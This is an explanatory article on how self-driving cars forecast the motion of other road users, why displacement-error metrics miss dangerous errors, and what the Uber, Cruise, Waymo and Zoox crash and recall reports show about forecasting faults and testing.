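# Security of motion forecasting in self-driving cars: what safety assurance tests and what it leaves out

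## How a self-driving car forecasts motion, and how a forecast can fail

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, estimates where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds. A self-driving car depends on it because braking and steering take time, and a car that reacted only to present positions would often react too late. The forecast is based on each road user's recent movement, a map and the rest of the visible scene. The planner then uses the forecast to choose the car's path. The forecaster and the planner are both part of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task.

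A wrong forecast can make a car brake unnecessarily or pull out in front of another vehicle. Some wrong forecasts arise by chance, but a person can also cause them on purpose, either from outside the car or by tampering with the material engineers used to build the system. Whether safety testing catches any of these errors depends a good deal on what the testers measure, and the usual measures of forecast quality are poor indicators of danger.

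### From the sensors to the planner

Suppose a self-driving car is about to go straight through a junction as a delivery van approaches from the opposite direction. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene. Detection software finds the van in this data and estimates its type, size and position. Tracking software links that detection to earlier ones to build an object history, or track, of the van's past positions, speeds and headings. The forecasting model combines this history with the map, which shows that the van's lane allows it to go straight or turn left across the car's path. The model returns several possible paths for the van, each with a weight. The planner compares the car's options against those paths and selects one of the options, which control software turns into steering, throttle and braking.

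*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a review of the field by Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), describes this object-by-object approach and a common alternative, in which the software divides the surroundings into a grid and forecasts which cells will be occupied. Both approaches update their forecasts quickly. According to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, the Zoox driverless taxi forecasts up to about 8 seconds ahead and recalculates every tenth of a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers about 110 metres in 8 seconds.

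Each stage works from the output of the one before, so earlier mistakes carry into the forecast. If the tracking software loses the van behind a bus and opens a new record when it reappears, the forecasting model receives a vehicle with almost no past. If detection places the van half a metre too far to one side, the apparent drift may resemble the start of a turn. Public benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare models, mostly leave out such errors, so a good score is evidence about forecasting from correct inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that these datasets supply curated object histories, and that models trained on them often do worse on the noisy histories a car produces on the road.

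### The task in formal terms

A forecasting model f turns observations of the recent past into a probability distribution over futures. With time 0 as the present, and in a slightly simplified form of the notation that Wang and colleagues use:

p( ŝ(1), …, ŝ(F) ) = f( o(−H), …, o(0) )

Here o(t) is the system's observation at time t, which consists of the states of all nearby road users and the map. The forecast state at time t is ŝ(t), and the actual state is s(t). H is the length of the history and F is the length of the forecast, both in time steps.

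Most models return a short list of K paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. They need more than one path because drivers' intentions are hidden. The van may turn or go on, and a single path halfway between the two would be one that no driver takes. Benchmarks differ in how much history they supply. In the Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, a model gets 1 second of history and must forecast the next 8 seconds in up to 6 paths. In Argoverse 2, another widely used benchmark, it gets 5 seconds of history and must forecast the next 6 seconds.

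Many models forecast each road user's motion separately, producing what researchers call marginal forecasts. Combining these forecasts can give implausible results. For example, when two cars reach a merge from different lanes, one has to let the other in, but a model that treats each car alone may give each a 50% chance of going first. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 25% chance that both go first and collide, and a 25% chance that both wait. A joint forecast assigns probabilities to the pair of movements, so it can give nearly all the probability to outcomes where one car goes and the other yields. Planners need joint forecasts, but most benchmarks score road users one at a time, according to Wang and colleagues, and this has steered research towards models that do well on that score.

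### Displacement error and what it leaves out

Researchers judge a forecast by comparing it with a recording of what the road user did next. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and actual positions over all time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step.

ADE = (1/F) × the sum of ‖ŝ(t) − s(t)‖ over t = 1, …, F

FDE = ‖ŝ(F) − s(F)‖

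If a forecast of three steps is off by 0.2 m, 0.5 m and 1.1 m, its average displacement error (ADE) is 0.6 m and its final displacement error (FDE) is 1.1 m. Researchers then average either figure over all the vehicles in a dataset.

When a model returns several paths, evaluations usually score only the best one. The measures minADE and minFDE use whichever of the K paths came nearest to the truth. *CAMNet* (2025), a study of forecasting from messages that vehicles broadcast to one another, reports these measures for K = 1 and K = 6, along with a miss rate, the share of forecasts more than 2 metres off. Similar measures exist for forecasts of a whole scene. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they differ mainly in selecting a single best forecast for all road users together.

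Best-of-K scoring fairly checks whether the model predicted the actual movement at all, but it ignores the probability the model gave that movement, which matters for safety. Suppose the model gives the van a 97% chance of going straight and a 1% chance of turning left, and the van turns left. If the predicted turning path was accurate, minFDE is close to zero, even though a planner that relied on the most likely path would have prepared for the wrong movement. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), another review, warns that a model can also reach deceptively low errors simply by producing more samples. Brier-minFDE partially corrects for this leniency by adding (1 − p)² to the error, where p is the probability the model gave the best path. For the van, the penalty is 0.99², or about 0.98, roughly equal to an extra metre of error. If the model had given the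 turn a 90% chance, the penalty would have been 0.01.

Averaging over a dataset causes a different problem. Imagine 1,000 forecasts, of which 999 are off by 0.3 m and one is off by 4 m. The mean error is

(999 × 0.3 + 1 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.3037 m.

If the bad forecast had been an ordinary one, the mean error would have been 0.3000 m, so the dangerous case raises the mean by less than 4 millimetres. A rival model that was off by 0.31 m every time would have a higher mean error, and an engineer who chose by mean error would pick the model that made the 4-metre mistake.

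Four metres is more than the width of a lane. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used datasets in which urban lanes are about 3.7 metres wide. They treat half that width, roughly 1.85 metres, as the average deviation at which a forecast is likely to put a vehicle in the wrong lane and change what the self-driving car does.

Other statistics recover some of the lost information. The 2-metre miss rate includes the bad forecast, giving 0.1%, but does not show whether the vehicle was in front of the car or leaving the scene. *GContextFormer* (2025) reports the mean final error of the worst fifth of cases. In the example, that fifth contains 200 forecasts, 199 of which are off by only 0.3 m, so the mean is still only 0.3185 m. Finding one bad case in a thousand requires examining a much smaller fraction of the worst cases,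 or checking them one by one.

### When an error changes what the car does

A 4-metre error can also be harmless. If the van has already passed the car and is driving away, the planner will choose the same path whether the forecast is right or wrong. The same error about a van that is about to cross the car's path can end in a crash. An error affects the planner's choice at a given moment only if the planner would have chosen a different path with a correct forecast. Even a half-metre error can change that choice when the planner must determine whether a gap is wide enough.

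Displacement error does not include that comparison. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) argued for measures that take the planner into account. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found, using two planners, that standard accuracy figures do not fully reflect how well a car drives.

Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Measuring What Matters*. They ran three learned forecasting models, each with the same planner, through 9,059 scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They scored the driving on collisions, comfort and travel time, then checked how well each measure of forecast quality correlated with those scores. Lower ADE went with somewhat worse driving overall, with correlations between accuracy and performance of −0.34, −0.37 and −0.40. ADE was almost unrelated to collisions alone. Their replacement measure gives more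 weight to the spread of the forecasts in critical scenes and more to accuracy in simple ones. It correlated positively but weakly with good driving, at 0.18 to 0.27.

These figures suggest that a low displacement error in a scene is very weak evidence that the car handled that scene well. They don't prove that better forecasts make for worse driving, because they compare scenes under one forecasting model at a time and all come from a single planner.

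Most forecasting tests are open-loop, meaning that software compares the forecast with a recording and no car acts on it. In a closed-loop test, a simulated car drives on the forecast, and its movements alter what happens next. Some faults appear only in closed-loop tests. A forecast that flips between "turn" and "straight on" every tenth of a second can make a car repeatedly brake and accelerate, though each version may look reasonable by itself. A model that spreads its predicted paths very widely can score well on minADE, because one of the paths is bound to be close to the real one, yet leave the planner with no clear route.

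### Where the forecast sits in the system

Engineers can check a forecast directly only if the system produces one. In the traditional modular design, a forecasting module produces one and passes it to a separate planner. After a near miss, an engineer can look up what the module forecast for the van and whether the planner used it sensibly. But this design loses information between modules, and a module trained for its own score may not give the planner what it needs. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) still describes modular software as the predominant design.

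The robotaxi company Zoox appears to work this way. Its chip supplier, NVIDIA, says data passes through a perception engine and then a prediction module before reaching the planning and control systems. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, a separate team handles forecasting and works closely with the planner team, "given the tight integration" of the two tasks.

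Forecasting and planning are integrated because what the van does depends partly on what the car does: if the car slows down, the van's driver may take the gap and turn. A forecast made before the planner has chosen a path cannot reflect this. Some systems therefore produce a forecast for each path the car might take, and others use one model to generate the car's path and everyone else's together. This integration makes the system harder to check. Ullrich and colleagues note that once forecasting and planning depend on each other, testing modules separately is no longer enough, because every value that passes between them can be permissible while the loop as a whole malfunctions.

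Waymo uses such a combined design in its cars. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component called the World Decoder, which forecasts the behaviour of other road users and generates paths for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks those paths. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as parallel outputs of the decoder. Engineers can inspect the forecasts and the detected objects. But when the two outputs run in parallel, the car's path may not depend on the forecast that an engineer reads, and Waymo does not explain how closely one constrains the other.

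A monolithic model goes further and turns sensor data directly into a driving action, with no need for a forecast in between. Tesla is the main example. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), a conference talk by the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes a single neural network that takes in video and other sensor data and produces the next action, without an explicit step that detects vehicles or road edges. Engineers can also prompt the network to output objects, occupied space or an explanation in words. Elluswamy presented these outputs as aids to debugging and safety, but said that only the control actions count in the car. These outputs are weaker evidence than a forecast the planner relies on, because the network could describe the van correctly and still steer on the basis of something else. Elluswamy called evaluation the hardest part of the work and said that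 excellent open-loop results may not carry over to how the car drives.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for an exemption from European vehicle rules, calls the driving software incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That software, FSD (Supervised), requires a driver who watches the road and remains responsible, so it is not an ADS as defined above. Elluswamy's talk also covered Tesla's robotaxi service.

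The label "end-to-end" does not distinguish these designs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that the term describes a way of training, in which error signals pass back through the whole network, and that such a network can still have modules. Waymo's and Tesla's networks are both end-to-end in that sense. For safety testing, it is more useful to know whether there is a forecast to examine and whether the car's path depends on it.

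### Chance error, deception and corruption

Forecasts fail through chance error, through deliberate deception or through corruption of the system's own material, and each calls for different evidence.

Chance error is failure that nobody intended. For example, the van's driver turns without signalling, a track breaks at the wrong moment, or a type of vehicle that was rare in the training data moves in an unfamiliar way. Such events recur at some rate, so driving many miles, on the road or in simulation, is a sensible way to look for them if those miles include the conditions in which they occur.

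An attacker can cause a wrong forecast by changing what the car sees, without tampering with its hardware or software. Researchers call such a manipulated scene an adversarial input. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, computed small changes in how another vehicle drives that make a model forecast a lane change that never happens. Accident-free mileage is weak evidence that a car can withstand such attacks, because an attacker can look for a rare case in which the model fails and repeat it at will.

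Corruption can affect the training data, the map, the sensor data or the software. Data integrity is the assurance that none of these has been corrupted or altered. Corruption may be accidental, as when a map update drops a turning lane, or it may result from an attack. One form of attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary testing can miss corruption because a model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger is present, and a forecast based on a faulty map will seem correct if engineers check it against the same map.

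A failure is called deception if the sensor accurately records a scene that someone has arranged, and corruption if the data changes after the sensor has recorded it. A passenger may experience all three failures as hard braking on an empty road. Investigators need the object history, the map and the exact software version to tell them apart.

Much of the public evidence about such failures comes from safety cases and recall reports. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a recall report, a manufacturer describes a safety defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

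## Two crashes from lost or outdated object histories: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Incomplete or outdated object histories have contributed to at least two crashes that involved no attacker. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian after its software discarded her past positions every time it reclassified her. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of a bus because its forecast depended on a part of the bus that its sensors could no longer detect.

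### Tempe: a history discarded

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 carrying an experimental ADS from Uber's self-driving division was travelling along N. Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The operator, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

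Uber's software based each forecast on the object's history and on a goal that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects in the class "other" got no goal, and the software forecast that they would stay where they were. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier history. This can be useful when a tracker has mixed up two objects, but if a single object keeps changing class, the software loses the evidence that the object is moving.

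The woman's class changed many times in under five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
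| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Losing the history explains most of the "stationary" forecasts. The left-lane forecasts also depended on the software's assumption that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the class had held steady just long enough for the software to use some history, but only 0.3 and 0.1 seconds of it. A longer history would have been inconsistent with that assumption. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s moves about 6 metres in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the last row of the table, while a vehicle keeping to its lane does not move that far sideways.

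The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and even a correct label might not have been enough for it to forecast her crossing. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. It could still forecast a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the design lacked "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber knew about such pedestrians and trained its operators to deal with them, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had already driven this test route about 50,000 times.

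When the forecast put the woman in the car's path, she was roughly 22 metres away. The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and at that rate a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 27 metres to stop, even if full braking begins at once. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

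### What the NTSB found about Uber

The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the forecast, as the probable cause. It found that she failed to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone, and calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

The board found that Uber contributed to the crash because it assessed risk inadequately, oversaw its operators ineffectively and lacked measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people monitor a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to a poor safety culture. It also found that the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing contributed to the crash.

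Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that last job without experience in safety management. Investigators also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk that the ADS might fail to classify a person crossing mid-block and to forecast their path, which Uber should have anticipated.

Uber had also removed two safeguards that might have made up for a bad forecast. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one. It also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its systems on, assuming ideal sensors. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed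 to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, allow for pedestrians who cross mid-block, and brake without the earlier delay. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version. According to Uber, this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, forecast her crossing and braked in time. This is decent evidence for the changes together, but it does not show that keeping the earlier positions alone would have been enough, because the new version also classified her correctly and contained other changes.

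Uber's reset rule was a design choice, but histories also break when a tracker loses an object or confuses it with another. *HiMAP* (2026), a study of forecasting without reliable tracks, reports that most published trackers score below 72% on IDF1, a measure of how consistently a tracker assigns each object the right identity. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) deliberately swapped identities to test the effect on forecasts. Models that relied on tracks did significantly worse once the chance of a swap exceeded 1% per track. At a 1% chance, one model's performance fell by 35.5% when a swap lasted two time steps and by 59.1% when it lasted until the end of the scene.

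### San Francisco: a history kept too long

On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus (two sections connected by a flexible joint) pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car and then halted. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h), but nobody was hurt.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA as recall 23E-029, the fault could appear when three things happened in order:

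1. The ADS detected both the front and the rear section of an articulated vehicle.
2. The vehicle moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one.
3. The vehicle slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing.

Cruise described the mechanism in a blog post, *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Because the software had detected both the front and rear sections of the bus, it treated them as connected and forecast that the rear would follow the path of the front. Once the front section was out of sight, the software kept forecasting that this section would move forward with the traffic. The rear section was slowing down in full view of the sensors, but the software still based its forecast for the rear on the hidden front.

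The order matters because the sensors would have measured the front section slowing down if it had stayed visible, and the software would have had no front section for the rear to follow if the car had never detected it. The time limit of a few seconds suggests that the software eventually stopped relying on the old observation, though Cruise did not say so.

A forecast can develop a large error within a few seconds. Suppose the bus is moving at 8 m/s when its front disappears from view, and it then brakes at 2 m/s². After 3 seconds it has travelled 15 metres, but a constant-speed forecast puts the distance at 24 metres. The forecast would therefore show 9 metres more clear road ahead of the car than there was.

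A former senior safety adviser at NHTSA gave a different explanation in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. He wrote that the model estimated the position of the back of the bus from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected lidar data that had located it correctly. Cruise's filing mentions neither the assumed dimensions nor the rejected lidar data. In both accounts the software used an assumption instead of a correct measurement, but the two faults would need different repairs. The filing is the better source for what Cruise concluded, although Cruise reported nothing in the form's field for the cause of the defect.

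### Regression testing and a two-day fix

The fault entered Cruise's software with a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The recall covered 300 ADS units running either that release or early versions of a later one, 2023.02.09. Any checks Cruise ran on the two releases did not catch the fault.

Regression testing is meant to catch this kind of problem. Engineers rerun a fixed set of scenarios on each new version to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. This catches only the faults that the scenarios trigger. Cruise's cars met articulated buses every day, but a test would have exposed the fault only if the front section was hidden and the bus then braked within a few seconds. Cruise found in simulation that a similar collision was extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, so engineers looking only for crashes could have run a great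 many scenarios without seeing one. They would have had a better chance of finding the fault if they had looked for any case in which the rear section's forecast disagreed with its measured movement, whether or not a crash followed.

Cruise also cited more than 1 million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. That total covers all its driverless driving up to the crash, including the period before the fault existed, and the filing does not give the mileage on the affected versions. Even a high mileage on those versions would have been weak reassurance before the crash, because a fault that causes one crash per million miles on average has about a 90% chance of causing none in 100,000 miles.

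Cruise installed its fix across the fleet on 25 March, two days after the crash. It finished its investigation on 29 March and filed the recall report on 3 April. Two days is enough to replay the crash, vary the speeds and timings, and confirm that the car now brakes. Cruise's claim that this specific issue would not recur is about as narrow as such a test and is quite believable.

The fix could have made other forecasts worse. When a long lorry turns across a junction with its cab out of sight, the hidden cab still determines where the trailer will go, so software that ignored hidden sections could forecast the trailer's path wrongly. Cruise said it had tested and validated the update but gave no number of scenarios and no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the testing was. After the new software was on the road, Cruise was still studying how widely the problem might occur.

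The old software had a known fault and was driving cars on public streets, which was a good reason to hurry. But a company can reduce that risk while it tests for longer, for instance by making its cars keep further back from articulated vehicles. Neither the filing nor the blog post mentions such a step. Uber, after a far worse crash and with far more to change, waited nine months before resuming on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

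### Checks that would have caught each fault

A check on consistency over time would have caught the Tempe fault. When a "vehicle" disappears and an "other" appears a tenth of a second later in almost the same place, software can calculate whether one object could have moved between the two positions. At walking pace, an object moves 14 centimetres in that time. *Automated Driving Systems Data Acquisition and Processing Platform* (2022) describes a system that rejoins broken tracks in a similar way, by extending the earlier piece forwards and the later piece backwards at constant speed and heading. Uber could have used a simpler fix, because its ADS tracked the woman until the crash and the forecasting software only had to keep using her earlier positions. The check works best on accidental breaks, because an attacker corrupting an object's positions could shift them gradually enough to pass.

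Software can also compare each forecast with the one before. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) used agreement between successive forecasts to repair swapped identities. In Tempe, the forecast alternated between "stationary" and "along the left lane" for about a second, and a comparison would have flagged this well before the emergency. The useful response would have been to slow down until the forecasts settled. Choosing the steadier forecast would not have helped, because both kept the woman out of the car's lane.

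For the bus, the most direct check was the physical link between its sections. Cruise's software already used that link, but only to work out the rear's movement from the front's. It should also have used the visible rear section to correct its forecast for the hidden front. If the rear of a straight bus is measured moving at 3 m/s, the front cannot be moving at 8 m/s, because the bus would have to grow by 5 metres every second.

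A limit on the age of data would also have caught the bus fault, if it took effect within a few seconds. The software would record when the sensors last detected each section of the bus and give an observation less weight as it aged. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins et al., 2026) takes a related approach, passing the tracker's uncertainty to the forecasting model, which can then rely less on doubtful observations.

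Deleting old observations would be dangerous, as a later Cruise crash showed. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the robotaxi's software stopped tracking her 2 seconds before hitting her and then detected her only intermittently. The car sped up slightly. It sent a braking command only a quarter of a second before impact, in response to an unidentified obstacle, although braking as soon as she entered its lane would have avoided her. After stopping, it pulled over and dragged her about 6 metres. An age check that caught the bus fault by deleting whatever the sensors had lost would have made this failure more likely. The software needs to keep a person's last known position and widen the area where they might now be.

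## Three crashes from wrong forecasts of another vehicle: Cruise 2022, Waymo 2023 and Zoox 2025

A forecast can also be wrong when the object history is intact. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have each recalled software that detected another vehicle but forecast its path wrongly, and none of them reported a tracking fault. Companies write their own recall reports, so the public record of these mistakes is largely their own account.

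### Cruise: a car that went straight on from a right-turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car began an unprotected left turn, in which no signal holds back oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching from the opposite direction at about 40 mph (64 km/h), in a lane reserved for buses and right turns with a 25 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise's software forecast that the oncoming car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard, and the Cruise car stopped in the junction. The oncoming driver then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. McFarland (2022), in *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*, reported major damage and minor injuries to passengers.

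Cruise told NHTSA that the forecast was reasonable because the other car was in a right-turn lane. Most drivers in such a lane do turn, but this driver's speed was evidence against a turn. If a driver can take the corner at about 14 mph, slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 28 metres of firm braking, at 5 m/s². A car that is closer than that and still travelling at 40 mph is unlikely to turn. Cruise did not report how far away the car was when the software made its forecast, or whether it was slowing, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly its speed counted against a turn.

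Stopping was a good response only if the forecast was right, because a stationary car in the junction would obstruct a driver who went straight on. The damage was at the rear, which suggests that the Cruise car was most of the way across and might have got clear if it had kept moving. Cruise argued that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. That fairly describes an emergency decision based on a given forecast, but it does not explain why the car was in the middle of a turn with a speeding car approaching.

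After the crash, Cruise stopped its fleet from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where the cars operated. It released new software on 6 July, 33 days after the crash, and then gradually reintroduced the turns. The recall covered 80 ADS units. Cruise reported that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. That is useful evidence about this crash, but Cruise gave no results for variations of it, such as an oncoming car travelling at 35 mph or one that left the turn lane a second later.

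The police found the other driver most at fault. Cruise said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it filed the recall because NHTSA had suggested it, and called the crash a "singular, exceptional event".

### What one crash in 123,560 turns can show

Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns, or about 8 per million. With only one event, the true rate could be far higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the count.

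Let μ be the expected number of such crashes in 123,560 turns. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k crashes as e^(−μ) μ^k / k!. The lower limit of the interval is the μ at which the probability of one or more crashes is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the μ at which the probability of at most one crash is 2.5%.

Lower limit: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.0253

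Upper limit: e^(−μ) × (1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57

Dividing by 123,560 gives 0.2 to 45 crashes per million turns. A fleet that made 10,000 of these turns a day would have such a crash about every 16 months at the lower rate and about every two days at the higher rate.

The count is therefore decent evidence that crashes of this kind happened less often than once in 22,000 turns, but it cannot show whether they were rare enough to be acceptable. It is also weak evidence of how well the software handled drivers who went straight on from a turn lane, because many of the 123,560 turns involved no such driver. If the cars had met only ten such drivers, the software would have failed with one in ten of them. Cruise did not report how many they met, or how many of the turns the cars made while running the recalled release, which dated from 13 May, three weeks before the crash.

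By the same arithmetic, road driving alone could not quickly confirm the fix. If the old rate was one crash in 123,560 turns, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 turns without a crash of this kind to show with 95% confidence that the new software was better. That is three times as many turns as it had counted in total. A company that wants its cars back in service within weeks has to rely mainly on simulation and test driving.

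### Waymo: two cars hit the same pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The truck was driving straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and caused minor damage. Neither car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

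According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the pickup was facing backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the rear. They were turned to one side, which kept the pickup at a steady angle instead of directly behind the truck. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch", but neither document gives the path the software forecast.

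Either of two assumptions that work well in ordinary traffic could have produced the error. A towed vehicle usually follows the one pulling it, so the software may have forecast that the pickup would swing back into the turn lane. A vehicle also usually moves along the line of its body. At 10 m/s, a vehicle angled 20 degrees from its lane would normally drift 3.4 metres sideways each second, almost a full lane width. A few seconds of measurements would have shown that the pickup was neither swinging back nor moving along the line of its body. Comparing the forecast with the measured movement might have exposed the error, as it could have exposed the fault behind Cruise's collision with an articulated bus.

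The second collision is strong evidence that the fault was in the software all the cars shared. If only the first car had hit the pickup, a dirty sensor or a poorly calibrated camera could have been the cause. Two cars are much less likely to have separate faults that make them hit the same vehicle within minutes. Both ran software with the same weakness and met almost the same scene. Waymo recalled all 444 of its driverless-capable units with software from before the 20 December release.

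Human drivers make similar mistakes, but one driver's misjudgement does not make the next driver likely to repeat it, whereas a scene that misleads one robotaxi will probably mislead any other in the fleet on the same software release. Waymo called encounters with vehicles towed this way exceptionally rare, which may well be true, but a car that met one may have been quite likely to hit it, since both encounters that Waymo described ended in contact. An attacker could likewise reuse one misleading scene against the whole fleet.

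A shared fault is also easier to repair, because one update can remove it from every car. Waymo began installing its fix on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and finished on 12 January, 32 days after them. It described the fix as rigorously tested and validated but published no test scenarios or results. Waymo said the update had not interrupted its ride service, and it mentioned no temporary restriction in either of its accounts, so some cars may have driven for a month with a known fault. That is easier to defend than it would have been after Cruise's crash, because the speeds were low and the situation was rare.

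### Zoox: an overconfident forecast

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas was approaching a driveway as a car was pulling out of it. The robotaxi's software forecast that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. According to Shepardson's report for Reuters, the robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car. The other driver stopped to give way and stayed in the shoulder lane, where the robotaxi was now heading. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car. No one was injured.

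The other driver did nothing wrong in this account, unlike the speeding driver in Cruise's crash and the tow truck driver in Phoenix. The robotaxi might well have passed safely if it had stayed in its lane.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the crash to an "inaccurately confident" forecast. The fault could occur when the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped. It was reasonable to forecast that the vehicle might pull out, but the forecast was overconfident because it gave too little probability to the vehicle stopping.

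Overconfidence can lead a planner to a bad choice. Suppose the model gives a 98% chance that the other car will pull out. Steering behind it then seems to carry only a 2% risk of meeting a stationary car. If the true chance is 60%, the risk is 40%. Braking early and staying in lane would delay the self-driving car by a few seconds whatever the other driver did, and a planner with the correct probabilities would probably choose that.

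Engineers call a model calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen. Of the cars it gives a 95% chance of pulling out, about 95% should do so. But as with displacement error, a good average can hide a serious fault. A model might make 10,000 such forecasts, 9,900 on slow roads and 100 on fast ones. If 95% of the cars on slow roads pull out but only 60% of those on fast roads do, the overall share is 94.65%. An engineer who checked only that figure would conclude that the model was working well. They would find the fault only if they thought to check fast roads separately.

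Zoox's public accounts differ on how the other car was moving. The recall report describes a vehicle that creeps forward, but Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash* quotes a company statement that the car was "quickly approaching the lane". Both could be true if the driver arrived fast and then slowed. The difference affects how bad the forecast was, because it is much more reasonable to expect a car to pull out if it approaches the road quickly than if it creeps forward.

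Zoox's report gives the most detailed timetable of the three:

1. On 8 April, the day of the crash, Zoox paused all driverless driving.
2. On 10 April, after simulation and analysis, it concluded that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. It restarted driverless driving in areas with lower maximum speeds and kept the cars off faster routes in Las Vegas.
3. On 11 April, it confirmed the root cause, changed the software and began testing the change in simulation and on test cars with safety drivers.
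4. On 15 April, the update passed Zoox's internal safety clearance process.
5. On 16 and 17 April, Zoox installed the update on all affected vehicles and then resumed driving everywhere.

The recall covered 270 vehicles, and the affected software had been in use since August 2024.

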